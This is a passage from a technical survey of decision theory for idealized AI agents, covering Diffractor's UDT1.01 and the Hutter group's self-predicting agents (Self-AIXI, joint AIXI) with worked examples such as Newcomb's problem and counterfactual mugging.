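The argument applies less directly to UDT-AIXI, because the universal prior favours short programs instead of treating all environments alike. But a short program can reward a single simple policy and punish every other, as the dogmatic environments did, so favouring short programs does not restrict the environments enough.

### Choices that can be made separately

Diffractor therefore looks for a class of environments in which an agent can judge one action without knowing its whole policy. Suppose the agent makes a choice in each of two situations, and let p and q be its probabilities of taking action 1 in them. Compare two payoff functions:

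V₁ = 0.3 + 0.4p − 0.2q

V₂ = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

| p | q | V₁ | V₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Under V₁, action 1 in the first situation adds 0.4 whatever the agent does in the second, so the agent can make each choice separately and will find the best policy, p = 1 and q = 0. Under V₂, action 1 in the first situation helps only if q is above one half. V₁ is affine, meaning it is a constant plus a fixed multiple of each probability, while V₂ is not affine because it multiplies the two probabilities together.

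An environment is locally affine if, after every history, the probability of each next observation is an affine function of the agent's action probabilities. Counterfactual mugging is locally affine if Omega pays on one side of the coin with the same probability that the agent would pay on the other, because the chance of receiving the money then increases linearly with the agent's probability of paying. An environment that samples the policy twice and compares the answers is not locally affine. If the agent gives one of two possible answers with probability p, the samples match with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is not affine in p.

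At depth 5, a locally affine environment needs one constant and 31 coefficients for each of the 31 histories, or 992 numbers in total instead of 67 billion. The total still grows exponentially with depth, but no longer doubly exponentially.

Affine environments can approximate other environments near a policy that the agent already expects to follow, just as a tangent approximates a curve. The approximation gets worse further from that policy. For example, the tangent to p² + (1 − p)² at p = 0.9 has a slope of 1.6 and gives a "probability" of −0.62 at p = 0. Diffractor reserves "strong locally affine" for environments whose formulas give genuine probabilities under every policy.

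### How far an early commitment reaches

In an affine environment with two actions and two observations, the multiple for situation x in the formula for history h is the amount by which switching the action at x changes the probability of the next observation after h. Its absolute value is the influence of x on h. An influence of 0.03 means that switching the action at x changes the probability by three percentage points.

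These numbers help answer Wyeth's worry that an updateless agent might bind itself forever to a plan it made when it knew almost nothing. In situation x, the agent has to weigh the future consequences of its choice against the effect of that choice, through predictors, on the start of its life. If the stakes are similar, a rough test is to compare the probability of reaching x with the influence of x on the first observation. With an influence of 0.03, ordinary consequences dominate if x has a probability of 0.2. If the probability is only 0.001, the effect on the start dominates, and the agent acts as its earliest self would have wished.

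In a strong locally affine environment, the influences on any one observation add up to at most 1. If an agent starts with the action in every situation that makes the observation most likely, and then switches all of these actions, the observation's probability falls by the sum of the influences, and no probability can fall by more than 1. So at most ten situations can each have an influence of 0.1 on the same observation.

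It follows that the agent should expect to defer to its first moment at most once. It defers in situations where influence exceeds probability, so the expected number of deferrals is the sum of those situations' probabilities. That sum is smaller than the sum of their influences, which is at most 1. But an agent that finds itself in a history it thought very improbable may keep deferring for a long time.

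The environment that rewards only one policy exceeds this limit. If it samples all 31 actions at depth 5, the chance of a reward is the product of 31 probabilities. Near the favoured policy, each action has an influence of 1 on the result, so the total influence is 31. The agent can never outgrow such an environment, because every choice it makes still seems to determine what happened at the start. Requiring the total influence to stay small excludes these traps.

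For agents with endless lives, Diffractor suggests a different requirement. Let μ be the probability of a history and m_b its influence on an earlier or alternative history b. Then, along every endless history h₁h₂h₃…,

(1/n) · Σᵢ m_b(h₁…hᵢ) / μ(h₁…hᵢ)

should tend to zero as n grows. If the probability halves at each step and the influence falls to a quarter, the ratio soon becomes negligible. If both halve, it never shrinks, and b keeps its hold on the agent. This is a condition that a good theory should meet, not a theorem that one does.

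Both limits apply to each observation separately. In Demski's weekly mugging, each week's payment affects a different payment in the other branch, so the agent would keep paying forever even though no single observation gets more than its share of influence. Influence measures can keep the agent from deferring permanently to one early moment, but not from making an endless series of separate payments.

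### Settling for a local optimum

Affine probabilities do not guarantee affine utility. In the Surprise Game, the agent can take a safe 0.5 or fight a monster, which is worth 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 if it is prepared. The monster is prepared with the same probability p with which the agent fights. Every single probability is affine in p, but the value of the policy is

0.5(1 − p) + p(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p².

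Always taking the safe option is worth 0.5 and always fighting is worth 0. The best policy is to fight a quarter of the time, which is worth 0.5625. Whether the agent should fight depends on how likely it already is to fight.

Diffractor proposes that the agent improve its policy in small steps. The agent estimates its own policy and checks whether taking some action slightly more often would raise expected utility. In the Surprise Game, the slope of expected utility is 0.5 − 2p, where p is the agent's estimated probability of fighting. At p = 0.1, fighting slightly more often looks better, and at p = 0.4, fighting slightly less often does.

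An even simpler version calculates the slope once and takes the action it favours. The agent fights when it predicts that p is below one quarter and plays safe when it predicts that p is above one quarter. If a logical inductor supplies the predictions, traders can profit from any price that stays on one side of one quarter. The price should therefore stay close to one quarter, moving above and below it, and the agent should fight about a quarter of the time without drawing random numbers.

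The climb may end at a local maximum that is not the highest. In Appel's stag hunt, each self gets 5 if both hunt the stag, 2 if both hunt rabbits, and 1 if they choose differently. If each self expects the other to hunt the stag with probability s, the expected payoff is 1 + 4s for hunting the stag and 2 − s for hunting rabbits. The stag has the higher expected payoff only when s exceeds one fifth, so an agent that starts with a lower estimate moves towards rabbits and stays there.

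Diffractor expects such peaks to be a minor problem in typical environments, by analogy with neural networks, which engineers train successfully by small steps even though nothing guarantees the best result. In complexity theory, Tewolde and colleagues show a more modest result: certain strategies at which a causal reasoner sees no reason to deviate are exactly the points where small steps stop bringing improvement. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* recommends these strategies as a target for optimisation programs. Finding a very close approximation to one is complete for a class called CLS, whose problems always have a solution that local search can approach, though no known method reaches it quickly in every case.

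### Observations without a plan

So far, the agent has known e. An agent that has to work out how its actions affect the world also receives unplanned observations. A plannable observation is one the agent can assign a response to beforehand, as an entry in its policy. An unplanned observation is anything else that affects its choice, such as the result of a long calculation about which policy is best.

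Adding the agent's calculations to the tree as observations does not let it plan for all of them, because choosing a good plan for any tree, however large, requires calculations that the plan does not cover. For example, the agent would need one entry for "I estimate that this action gains 0.03" and another for "I estimate that it loses 0.02". To fill in either entry well, it would have to estimate how its action in one case affects its prospects in the other, and those estimates are new unplanned observations.

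An agent can do well by reacting to information without a plan. If a prize is equally likely to be on the left or the right, an agent that commits to a side before looking wins half the time, while one that looks first always wins. A policy written in advance can match the second agent by listing a response to each possible observation. But when the environment responds to the policy, writing that list requires knowing how the environment will respond, which takes either experiments or a lot of thought.

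Diffractor therefore sets a lower standard than full updatelessness. In any plannable situation, the agent should do at least as well as it would by committing to one action and ignoring its unplanned information. An agent that simulates its Newcomb predictor and then takes both boxes doesn't meet this standard, because it would have earned more by committing to one box.

### The parts of the rule

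UDT1.01 is a rule for using unplanned information at a given plannable history. It scores an action by adding up effects of several kinds, and draws on the beliefs of different selves to estimate them:

- Effects on the future. The agent uses its present beliefs.
- Effects on the past, through predictors that foresaw the action. The agent uses the beliefs of the past self that expected to be affected.
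- Effects on other branches, where a predictor reacts to what the agent would do here. The agent uses the beliefs of its latest self that did not yet know which branch it would enter.
- A correction for mistakes that an earlier self expected the present one to make.

Counterfactual mugging shows how the parts combine. Paying costs 100 dollars in a branch of weight one half, so the effect on the future is −50 dollars. The self before the toss expected the payment to bring 10,000 dollars in the other branch, which adds 5,000. The total is 4,950, so the agent pays. In Parfit's hitchhiker, the traveller likewise consults the earlier self in the desert, for whom the driver's stopping depends on the traveller's willingness to pay.

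The chosen self must have been able to make the commitment and must not yet have seen how the matter turned out. A self in another branch fails the first requirement because it is not in the agent's past. There may also be no fact about what it would believe if, say, a digit of π were different. The agent cannot consult its future selves. Past selves that already knew the result would treat the matter as settled. A much earlier self would prefer to let a better-informed successor decide. That leaves the latest self that could have made the commitment without knowing the result.

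The correction surprised Diffractor, because an earlier version of the rule lacked it. It comes from an argument for postponing decisions. If an agent expects its later estimates to be accurate, it should expect the best action by those estimates to be at least as good as any action it could fix now. The argument assumes that fixing an action now is worth no more than the agent expects its later self to estimate for that action. This assumption fails if, for example, a simple-minded rival can see a commitment the agent makes today but cannot predict what it will decide tomorrow. The commitment then has a value of its own, which the later self's estimate would leave out. The correction adds the value that the earlier self expected that estimate to omit.

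None of these considerations is absolute. An agent that made a promise when a life was at stake may break it if it discovers that the whole world is at stake. It would still look for a plan that keeps the promise while giving up less than the value of one life. The agent can therefore abandon foolish early plans, which UDT1.1 cannot do, but this makes it somewhat less consistent.

Diffractor reports a proof that supports the rule. For any assignment of decision procedures to plannable histories, any single history, and any rival procedure, mixing in a small amount of UDT1.01 at that history is at least as good as mixing in the same amount of the rival. The proof relies on assumptions that its author considers worryingly strong. It also covers only small changes at a single history, so it does not rule out two selves that keep hunting rabbits because each expects the other to.

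The rule still requires a lot of computation, because tracking how every situation affects every other takes about a million numbers at depth 10. Diffractor reduces this to about a thousand with an idea from the infra-Bayesian update, which represents other branches as a single amount of utility. A past self then needs to know only that a policy of keeping secrets tends to help, not which situations benefit from it. The count still doubles with each further step. Grouping similar situations could slow the growth, if someone found a principled way to do it.

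### Asking an earlier self

An agent that defers to its past selves needs to know what they would have believed about situations they never considered. In Nesov's mugging, for example, the agent had not heard of the game before the coin toss. *UDT1.01* therefore requires beliefs that the agent can work out when needed, by reconstructing what its earlier self would have answered if asked.

This could let later knowledge influence the agent's decision, because a longer question takes longer to answer. The proposed limit is to allow thinking time in proportion to the length of the question. The trillionth digit of π then gets about 12 units of time and the quadrillionth about 15, far too few to calculate either, so the agent pays Omega in a mugging on those digits. It refuses if Omega bets on whether 206,892,346 is even. It also refuses if Omega spends months spelling out "the billionth digit"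 as one plus one plus one and so on, since the agent could calculate the digit in the meantime. One commenter objected that the decision should depend on whether the agent trusts Omega not to have known the answer beforehand, rather than on how hard the digit is to calculate.

An ordinary logical inductor cannot answer such requests, because the price of each statement may depend on the price of any other. *UDT1.01* divides the market into infinitely many floors, with statements of length n on floor n. A trader betting on a statement may look only at prices from the same floor or lower ones, on the same day or earlier. Pricing a statement of length 10 on day 5 therefore requires settling at most 50 combinations of floor and day. Traders carry their money upwards and leave some on each floor, so the market can check their budgets without tracking them forever.

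The arrangement leaves three problems open. First, the argument that an agent would choose to rewrite itself to follow UDT1.01 is incomplete, because it depends on bets that the hotel forbids. In these bets, a trader uses the price of a long statement about later utility to bet on a short statement about present utility.

Very small bets can also move prices a long way. Traders could therefore claim that the agent's action has a large influence in many situations while risking very little money, and the agent would again be bound by bad early plans. An auction might prevent this by making traders stake a significant amount on each claim, but nobody has worked out how to run one inside the market.

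Finally, beliefs about very long statements remain poor, because a trader that corrects prices on distant floors has to wait a long time to get its money back and can do nothing in the meantime. *UDT1.01* predicts that on day n the market can eventually give good prices to statements of length up to any fixed multiple of n, and perhaps up to any power of n. For longer statements, an early self's answers are close to worthless, so its influence has to fade before the agent reaches situations that take that long to describe.

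These difficulties kept Diffractor from connecting a logical inductor to the rule. The *UDT1.01* series was supposed to give an algorithm in the eighth of its ten posts, but only five appear to have been published. Those five explain the parts of the rule in words and state the result about small changes without proving it, so other researchers cannot yet check the algorithm or the assumptions behind it.

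## 2015–2026: universal agents that update and also predict themselves

Hutter and several co-authors have pursued a smaller change to AIXI than UDT-AIXI would require. Their agents still update on everything they observe, but they also predict their own actions. Such an agent can treat its choice as evidence about the rest of the world, including any copies of itself. It uses conditional probabilities to predict what would follow from each action, so it does not need a separate theory of what would follow if its algorithm returned something else. Unlike UDT-AIXI, it gives no weight to worlds that its observations have ruled out.

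### Evidence from one action or from a whole plan

The causal and evidential formulas for a single choice do not say how an agent should plan several steps ahead. Everitt and colleagues extended them to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly over a fixed lifetime. Let h be the history so far, a the next action, e the next percept and π the agent's policy. Three rules differ in the probability they give to e:

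- The action-evidential rule uses P(e | h, a).
- The policy-evidential rule uses P(e | h, a, the agent's later actions follow π).
- The causal rule uses P(e | h, do(a)), where do(a) means that something outside the model sets the action, so the action is not evidence about the hidden state.

Under each rule, the value of a policy is the expected utility of the next percept plus the expected value of continuing with the policy. There is no separate policy-causal rule because, as Everitt and colleagues prove, intervening on later actions does not change a causal agent's beliefs about the next percept.

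The two evidential rules can disagree, as a longer version of the parasite problem shows. The agent may first see a doctor, which removes any parasite but lowers its utility by 4. If it does not go, it meets a kitten with probability 0.2 if infected and with certainty if healthy. The other numbers are as before, so an agent that meets the kitten leaves it alone. The action-evidential agent values skipping the doctor at −4.3, so it goes. The policy-evidential agent also counts its plan to leave the kitten alone as a sign of good health, so it values skipping the doctor at −3.5 and does not go.

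The two agents disagree because, in this model, an agent that meets no kitten still makes a second, meaningless choice, which matches its policy only half the time. Without that choice, every history with no kitten would fit the policy automatically, and the agent is infected in all of those histories. Skipping the doctor would then be worth −5.1, so both agents would go to the doctor. Here, an agent "follows π" if its actions in the history that occurs match π, regardless of what π prescribes for other histories.

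A second limit appears in Newcomb's problem when the agent has the option of looking into the box. Neither agent can adopt the plan of looking and then taking one box, because Everitt and colleagues allow only plans that the agent would still choose at every later step. The plan's policy-evidential value is the 990,000 dollars given earlier. Its action-evidential value is 500,000 dollars, because looking is not evidence that the box is full.

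The causal rule also requires information that a universal agent does not have, namely which uncertainty to assign to the hidden state and which to treat as chance in the environment. If all of it is treated as chance, a causal agent behaves exactly like an action-evidential one, even though the probability of every action and percept stays the same. Everitt and colleagues know of no general principle for dividing the uncertainty. An agent that learns only from its actions and percepts can apply the action-evidential rule without making this division.

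### Self-AIXI

AIXI chooses an action by searching through all its possible futures, and repeats the search at every step. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), replaced most of this search with learning. Their agent, Self-AIXI, has a prior over environments and a separate prior over policies that it might be following. It updates the first on its percepts and the second on its actions. Call the resulting predictions ξ for percepts and ζ for actions. Self-AIXI takes

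a = arg maxₐ Q(h, a),

where Q(h, a) is the expected future reward if the agent does a now and afterwards behaves as ζ predicts. Self-AIXI therefore optimises only its present action. But ζ learns from that action, so later predictions include the improvement, and the next choice improves on those.

Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between two doors. The left door gives a reward of 0.6. The right door leads to a room where the agent can take a reward of either 1 or 0. Ignoring delay, AIXI values the right door at 1, because it plans to take the 1. If ζ assigns a 50 percent probability to taking the 1, Self-AIXI values the right door at 0.5 and goes left. It goes right once that probability exceeds 60 percent. But an agent that always goes left never sees what it would do in the room. It may infer from its other choices that it prefers larger rewards, though the one-step rule does not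 guarantee that it will.

Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected shortfall from the best value attainable under ξ, which is AIXI's value, tends to zero. The result has three conditions:

- The class of environments contains the true one.
- The class of policies contains Self-AIXI's own policy.
- Self-AIXI is "sensible off-policy".

The last condition compares the shortfall after the agent's own action with the shortfall after whichever action would make it largest. On average, the second may be at most 1 + α times the first, where 1 + α is less than 1/γ and γ is the discount factor for future rewards. If a one-step improvement would on average gain less than β, the expected shortfall is then below

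β / (1 − γ(1 + α)).

With γ = 0.9, α = 0.05 and β = 0.01, the bound is about 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. As ζ becomes more accurate, β and the bound both tend to zero. An agent that went left forever would violate the condition. Catt and colleagues conjecture that Self-AIXI satisfies the condition except in exotic classes.

They also left open which class of policies would contain Self-AIXI's own policy. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues later constructed such a class using reflective oracles. In experiments, a practical approximation of the self-predicting agent did better than an approximation of AIXI in three environments and equally well in two.

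The theorem is about matching AIXI, so it gives Self-AIXI no new way to deal with predictors. Self-AIXI's priors over its own policy and over the environment are independent, so an action changes its beliefs about its policy but never about the environment, even if the environment contains an exact copy of the agent.

### A single prior for actions and percepts

Wyeth and Hutter studied the most direct way to connect the two. Their "joint AIXI" applies Solomonoff's prior to the whole sequence a₁e₁a₂e₂…, as if one program had generated both the agent's actions and its percepts. After a history h and an action a, the weight of each hypothesis ν is proportional to its prior weight times ν(ha), the probability ν assigns to everything so far, including a. Joint AIXI plans with the resulting predictions, so it is an action-evidential agent.

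For example, suppose two hypotheses have equal weight after h. The first assigns probability 0.9 to action a and predicts a reward of 1 after it. The second assigns probability 0.1 to the same action and predicts no reward. Conditioning on action a raises the weight of the first hypothesis to 0.9, so joint AIXI expects a reward of 0.9. An agent that did not count its action as evidence would expect 0.5.

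The difference disappears if the prior treats the agent and the environment as independent. Wyeth and Hutter show that such a prior yields AIXI's model of the environment, up to a constant factor. An agent's predictions of its own actions therefore matter only if some hypotheses connect those actions with the rest of the world.

Joint AIXI is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so none of them generates its actions exactly. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider worst-case sequences of actions. In their test environment, each percept repeats the preceding action, which is 0 or 1. They prove that for some sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's model assigns to the whole run of correct percepts falls to zero. AIXI's model always assigns that run at least some fixed positive probability, because this environment is one of its hypotheses and cannot lose weight by failing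 to predict the actions. In the joint model, a hypothesis with the right rule for percepts can lose weight to others that predict actions better.

Solomonoff's prior loses some probability to programs that stop producing output. The agent can correct for this by rescaling its predictions at each step so that they sum to one. This restores part of what AIXI can learn, since the agent then learns to predict every deterministic computable environment that keeps returning percepts whatever the actions are. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments that involve chance, but the question is open.

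The negative result relies on a harmful sequence of actions that is uncomputable and that joint AIXI may never produce, so it does not show that joint AIXI fails. Nobody has shown whether joint AIXI learns to behave well in ordinary environments when it chooses its own actions.

Wyeth and Hutter also describe a compromise that keeps the joint hypotheses but reweights them only by how well they predict percepts. Within a single hypothesis, an action can still be evidence about something hidden, but predicting the agent's actions correctly does not increase the hypothesis's weight. Up to a constant factor, this mixture gives every sequence of percepts at least as much probability as either AIXI's model or the joint model does, so it avoids the failure in the test environment.

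### Putting the agent among its own hypotheses

Another remedy is to enlarge the class of hypotheses until it includes the agent. Wyeth's *Unbounded Embedded Agency* combines action-evidential choice with a version of Solomonoff induction that uses a reflective oracle. For each available action, the agent obtains the probabilities of the next percepts given its history and that action, then takes the action with the highest expected utility.

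A program with the oracle can carry out every step of this procedure. If an oracle program can also generate the environment, the agent and its environment form a single process that lies within the agent's own class of hypotheses. There is then no longer any reason to treat the agent's actions as those of an adversary. Wyeth and Hutter point out another advantage of reflective oracles, which is that one of them is limit computable, so an ordinary randomized program can produce better and better approximations to the agent. They regard the ideal agent's unlimited computing power as a serious limitation, which leaves unclear how the agent would reason about improving itself.

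*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* develops the same kind of agent for worlds that contain several of them. Each hypothesis, called a universe, describes the agent together with everything around it. The paper adapts reflective oracles to this purpose. As an alternative, it introduces a universal predictor whose hypotheses may contain agents that use the same predictor, and proves that such a predictor exists. It uses the action-evidential rule partly because current AI models estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily represent interventions. It leaves out policy-evidential and functional decision theory because they are hard to formalise in its setting.

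A joint prior can help an agent predict others like itself. Suppose the agent is equally likely to be following any of eight policies, and the other player always follows the same one. Each possible universe then has a weight of 1/8, and the Solomonoff bound on the total prediction error is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Separate, independent priors for the two players would give each pair of policies a weight of 1/64, for a bound of 6 bits. The paper calls the difference a degree of functional similarity:

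S = log [w(universe) / (w(policy) · w(environment))].

Under Solomonoff's prior, the average of S is always positive because a program that describes two similar agents can describe their common parts just once. The 3-bit saving applies to the error bound, not necessarily to the errors. But averaged over the prior, the joint predictor's error is no greater than that of the separate predictors.

### Learning that the other player is a copy

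In the paper's main example, two of these agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly. As before, each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each agent cares only about the current round, so it would not cooperate to earn better treatment later. The players are identical but do not know it. Each assigns a prior probability of α to the other being a copy and 1 − α to the other having an independently drawn policy.

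Let p be the current probability that the other player is a copy. Against a copy, cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 1. Against an independent player, defecting earns 1 more than cooperating, whatever that player does. Cooperating is therefore better exactly when p exceeds one half.

The agents are identical and break ties in the same way, so they always make the same move. Let mₖ be the probability that a randomly drawn policy would defect k times in a row against a defector. If the players are copies, k rounds of mutual defection require one such draw, which has probability mₖ. If they are independent, two such draws are needed, with probability mₖ². After k rounds of mutual defection, the odds that the players are copies are therefore α to (1 − α)mₖ.

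Suppose that α = 0.2, that 5 percent of policies defect forever, and that half of the remaining policies cooperate for the first time in each round. The game then goes as follows.

| Round | mₖ before the round | Probability of a copy | Both agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.20 | Defect |
| 2 | 0.525 | 0.32 | Defect |
| 3 | 0.288 | 0.47 | Defect |
| 4 | 0.169 | 0.60 | Cooperate |

From then on they cooperate in every round. If α were below about 0.048, they would defect forever, because mₖ never falls below 0.05. The paper argues that α should be large because a universe with two identical agents has a shorter description than one with two different agents. That is a reason to expect agents with a simplicity prior to cooperate, but an agent with a slightly different prior would reason equally well and never cooperate.

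The general theorem applies to repeated games in which the players see each other's moves, know their own payoffs, and have priors that include the true universe. The players eventually reach a state in which each plays the best reply according to its own model, and each model predicts the actual play almost perfectly. Permanent cooperation and permanent defection can both be such states.

An agent also has difficulty evaluating actions it has stopped taking. If it is certain it will cooperate, it cannot condition on defecting, a problem Everitt and colleagues had already found for evidential agents in general. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* addresses this problem by taking a limit. One model gives mutual cooperation a probability of 1 − ε and mutual defection a probability of ε. As ε shrinks to zero, the model still implies that the other player would defect if the agent did,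 so defecting is worth 1 and the agent cooperates.

But ε could equally be assigned to the case in which the agent defects and the other cooperates. Defecting would then appear to be worth 3, so cooperation would no longer be the best reply. Both models predict the actual play perfectly, so no observation can decide between them. The paper also defines an equilibrium in which all agents share a distribution over which universe they would be in if one of them deviated. The definition takes this distribution as given, so it does not solve the old problem of determining what would follow from an action the agent does not take.

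### Newcomb's problem, a copy and counterfactual mugging

The table compares how these agents act in three standard problems. "Shown" marks a result that the papers calculate or prove, and "derived" marks a consequence of the agent's definition that the papers do not work out.

| Agent | Newcomb's problem, closed box | Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy | Counterfactual mugging, after tails |
|---|---|---|---|
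| Causal rule | Takes both boxes (shown) | Defects (derived) | Refuses (derived) |
| Both evidential rules | Take one box (shown) | Cooperate if the model links the players closely enough (derived) | Refuse (derived) |
| Self-AIXI | Depends on its environments (derived) | Depends on its environments (derived) | Refuses (derived) |
| Joint AIXI | Takes one box if its model links action and prediction (derived) | Cooperates if its model links the players closely enough (derived) | Refuses (derived) |
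| Joint prediction with the agent among its hypotheses | Same as joint AIXI (derived) | Cooperates if a copy is likely enough (shown for the example above) | Refuses (derived) |

For Newcomb's problem, a joint model gives the same figures as the evidential rule if the prediction matches the action 99 percent of the time in its universes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose the other player makes the same choice as the agent with probability q, whether the agent cooperates or defects. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 2q and defecting has one of 3 − 2q, so an evidential agent cooperates if q exceeds 0.75.

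Self-AIXI can take the same actions for a different reason. Its environments may respond to an action it has just taken, and one of the simplest copies the agent's move. Playing against a perfect copy of itself gives the agent the same observations as this environment would. If Self-AIXI gives the environment enough weight, it cooperates because it believes that its move causes the other player's move. If its environments don't let its move influence the other player's move in the same round, as in the repeated games that Kalai and Lehrer studied, it defects.

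These differences vanish in counterfactual mugging. Once the coin has landed tails, every universe in which it landed heads has a weight of zero. Taking an action a then changes the weight of a universe λ to

w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) · λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h),

where ρ is the agent's combined prediction. If w(λ | h) is zero, the result is zero for every action, so treating the action as evidence cannot bring the heads universes back, and the agent refuses. Agents that do not treat their actions as evidence refuse for the same reason, whatever universal prior they started with.

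One might expect the policy-evidential rule to favour paying if the agent applied it before the toss. It does not, because that rule ignores what a policy prescribes for histories that do not occur. Suppose Omega is equally likely to have predicted either answer, its predictions are 99 percent accurate, and what the agent does after heads reveals nothing about the prediction. The plan to pay is evidence about the prediction only on tails, where the agent acts on the request. On heads, the chance of the 10,000 dollars remains one half under either plan. Planning to pay is therefore worth

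½ · 5,000 − ½ · 100 = 2,450 dollars,

and planning to refuse is worth 2,500. An updateless agent treats the prediction as depending on the whole policy in both branches, so it compares 4,900 with 50 and pays.

The result changes if the agent can commit before the branches separate. Suppose that before the toss and the prediction, the agent can sign a contract that forces it to pay, and that Omega knows about the contract. Signing is worth 4,950 dollars on average. Without the contract, the agent will refuse to pay, so it gets the 10,000 dollars only if the coin lands heads and Omega wrongly predicts that it would pay. That chance is worth 50 dollars on average. A causal or an evidential agent would pay almost 4,900 dollars for the contract. But in Nesov's original version, the agent learns of the game too late to sign anything.

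The refusal also depends on only the real agent observing tails. If Omega makes its prediction by showing tails to a simulated copy, the copy sees tails in a world where the coin landed heads. Some heads universes then keep their weight, and an evidential agent that cares about the original's money could have a reason to pay. The agents described here maximise the rewards in their own percepts, so a simulated copy would care about the original's money only if those rewards included it.

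Repetition can also lead an updating agent to pay. If Omega tosses a new coin each week, paying now is evidence that Omega will predict payment in later weeks, and an agent predicted to pay gains 4,950 dollars a week on average. An evidential agent therefore pays if it expects enough further rounds. But if Omega uses the same toss every week, as in Demski's weekly mugging, the agent refuses from the first week, because no later payment can bring a reward in any world it still considers possible.
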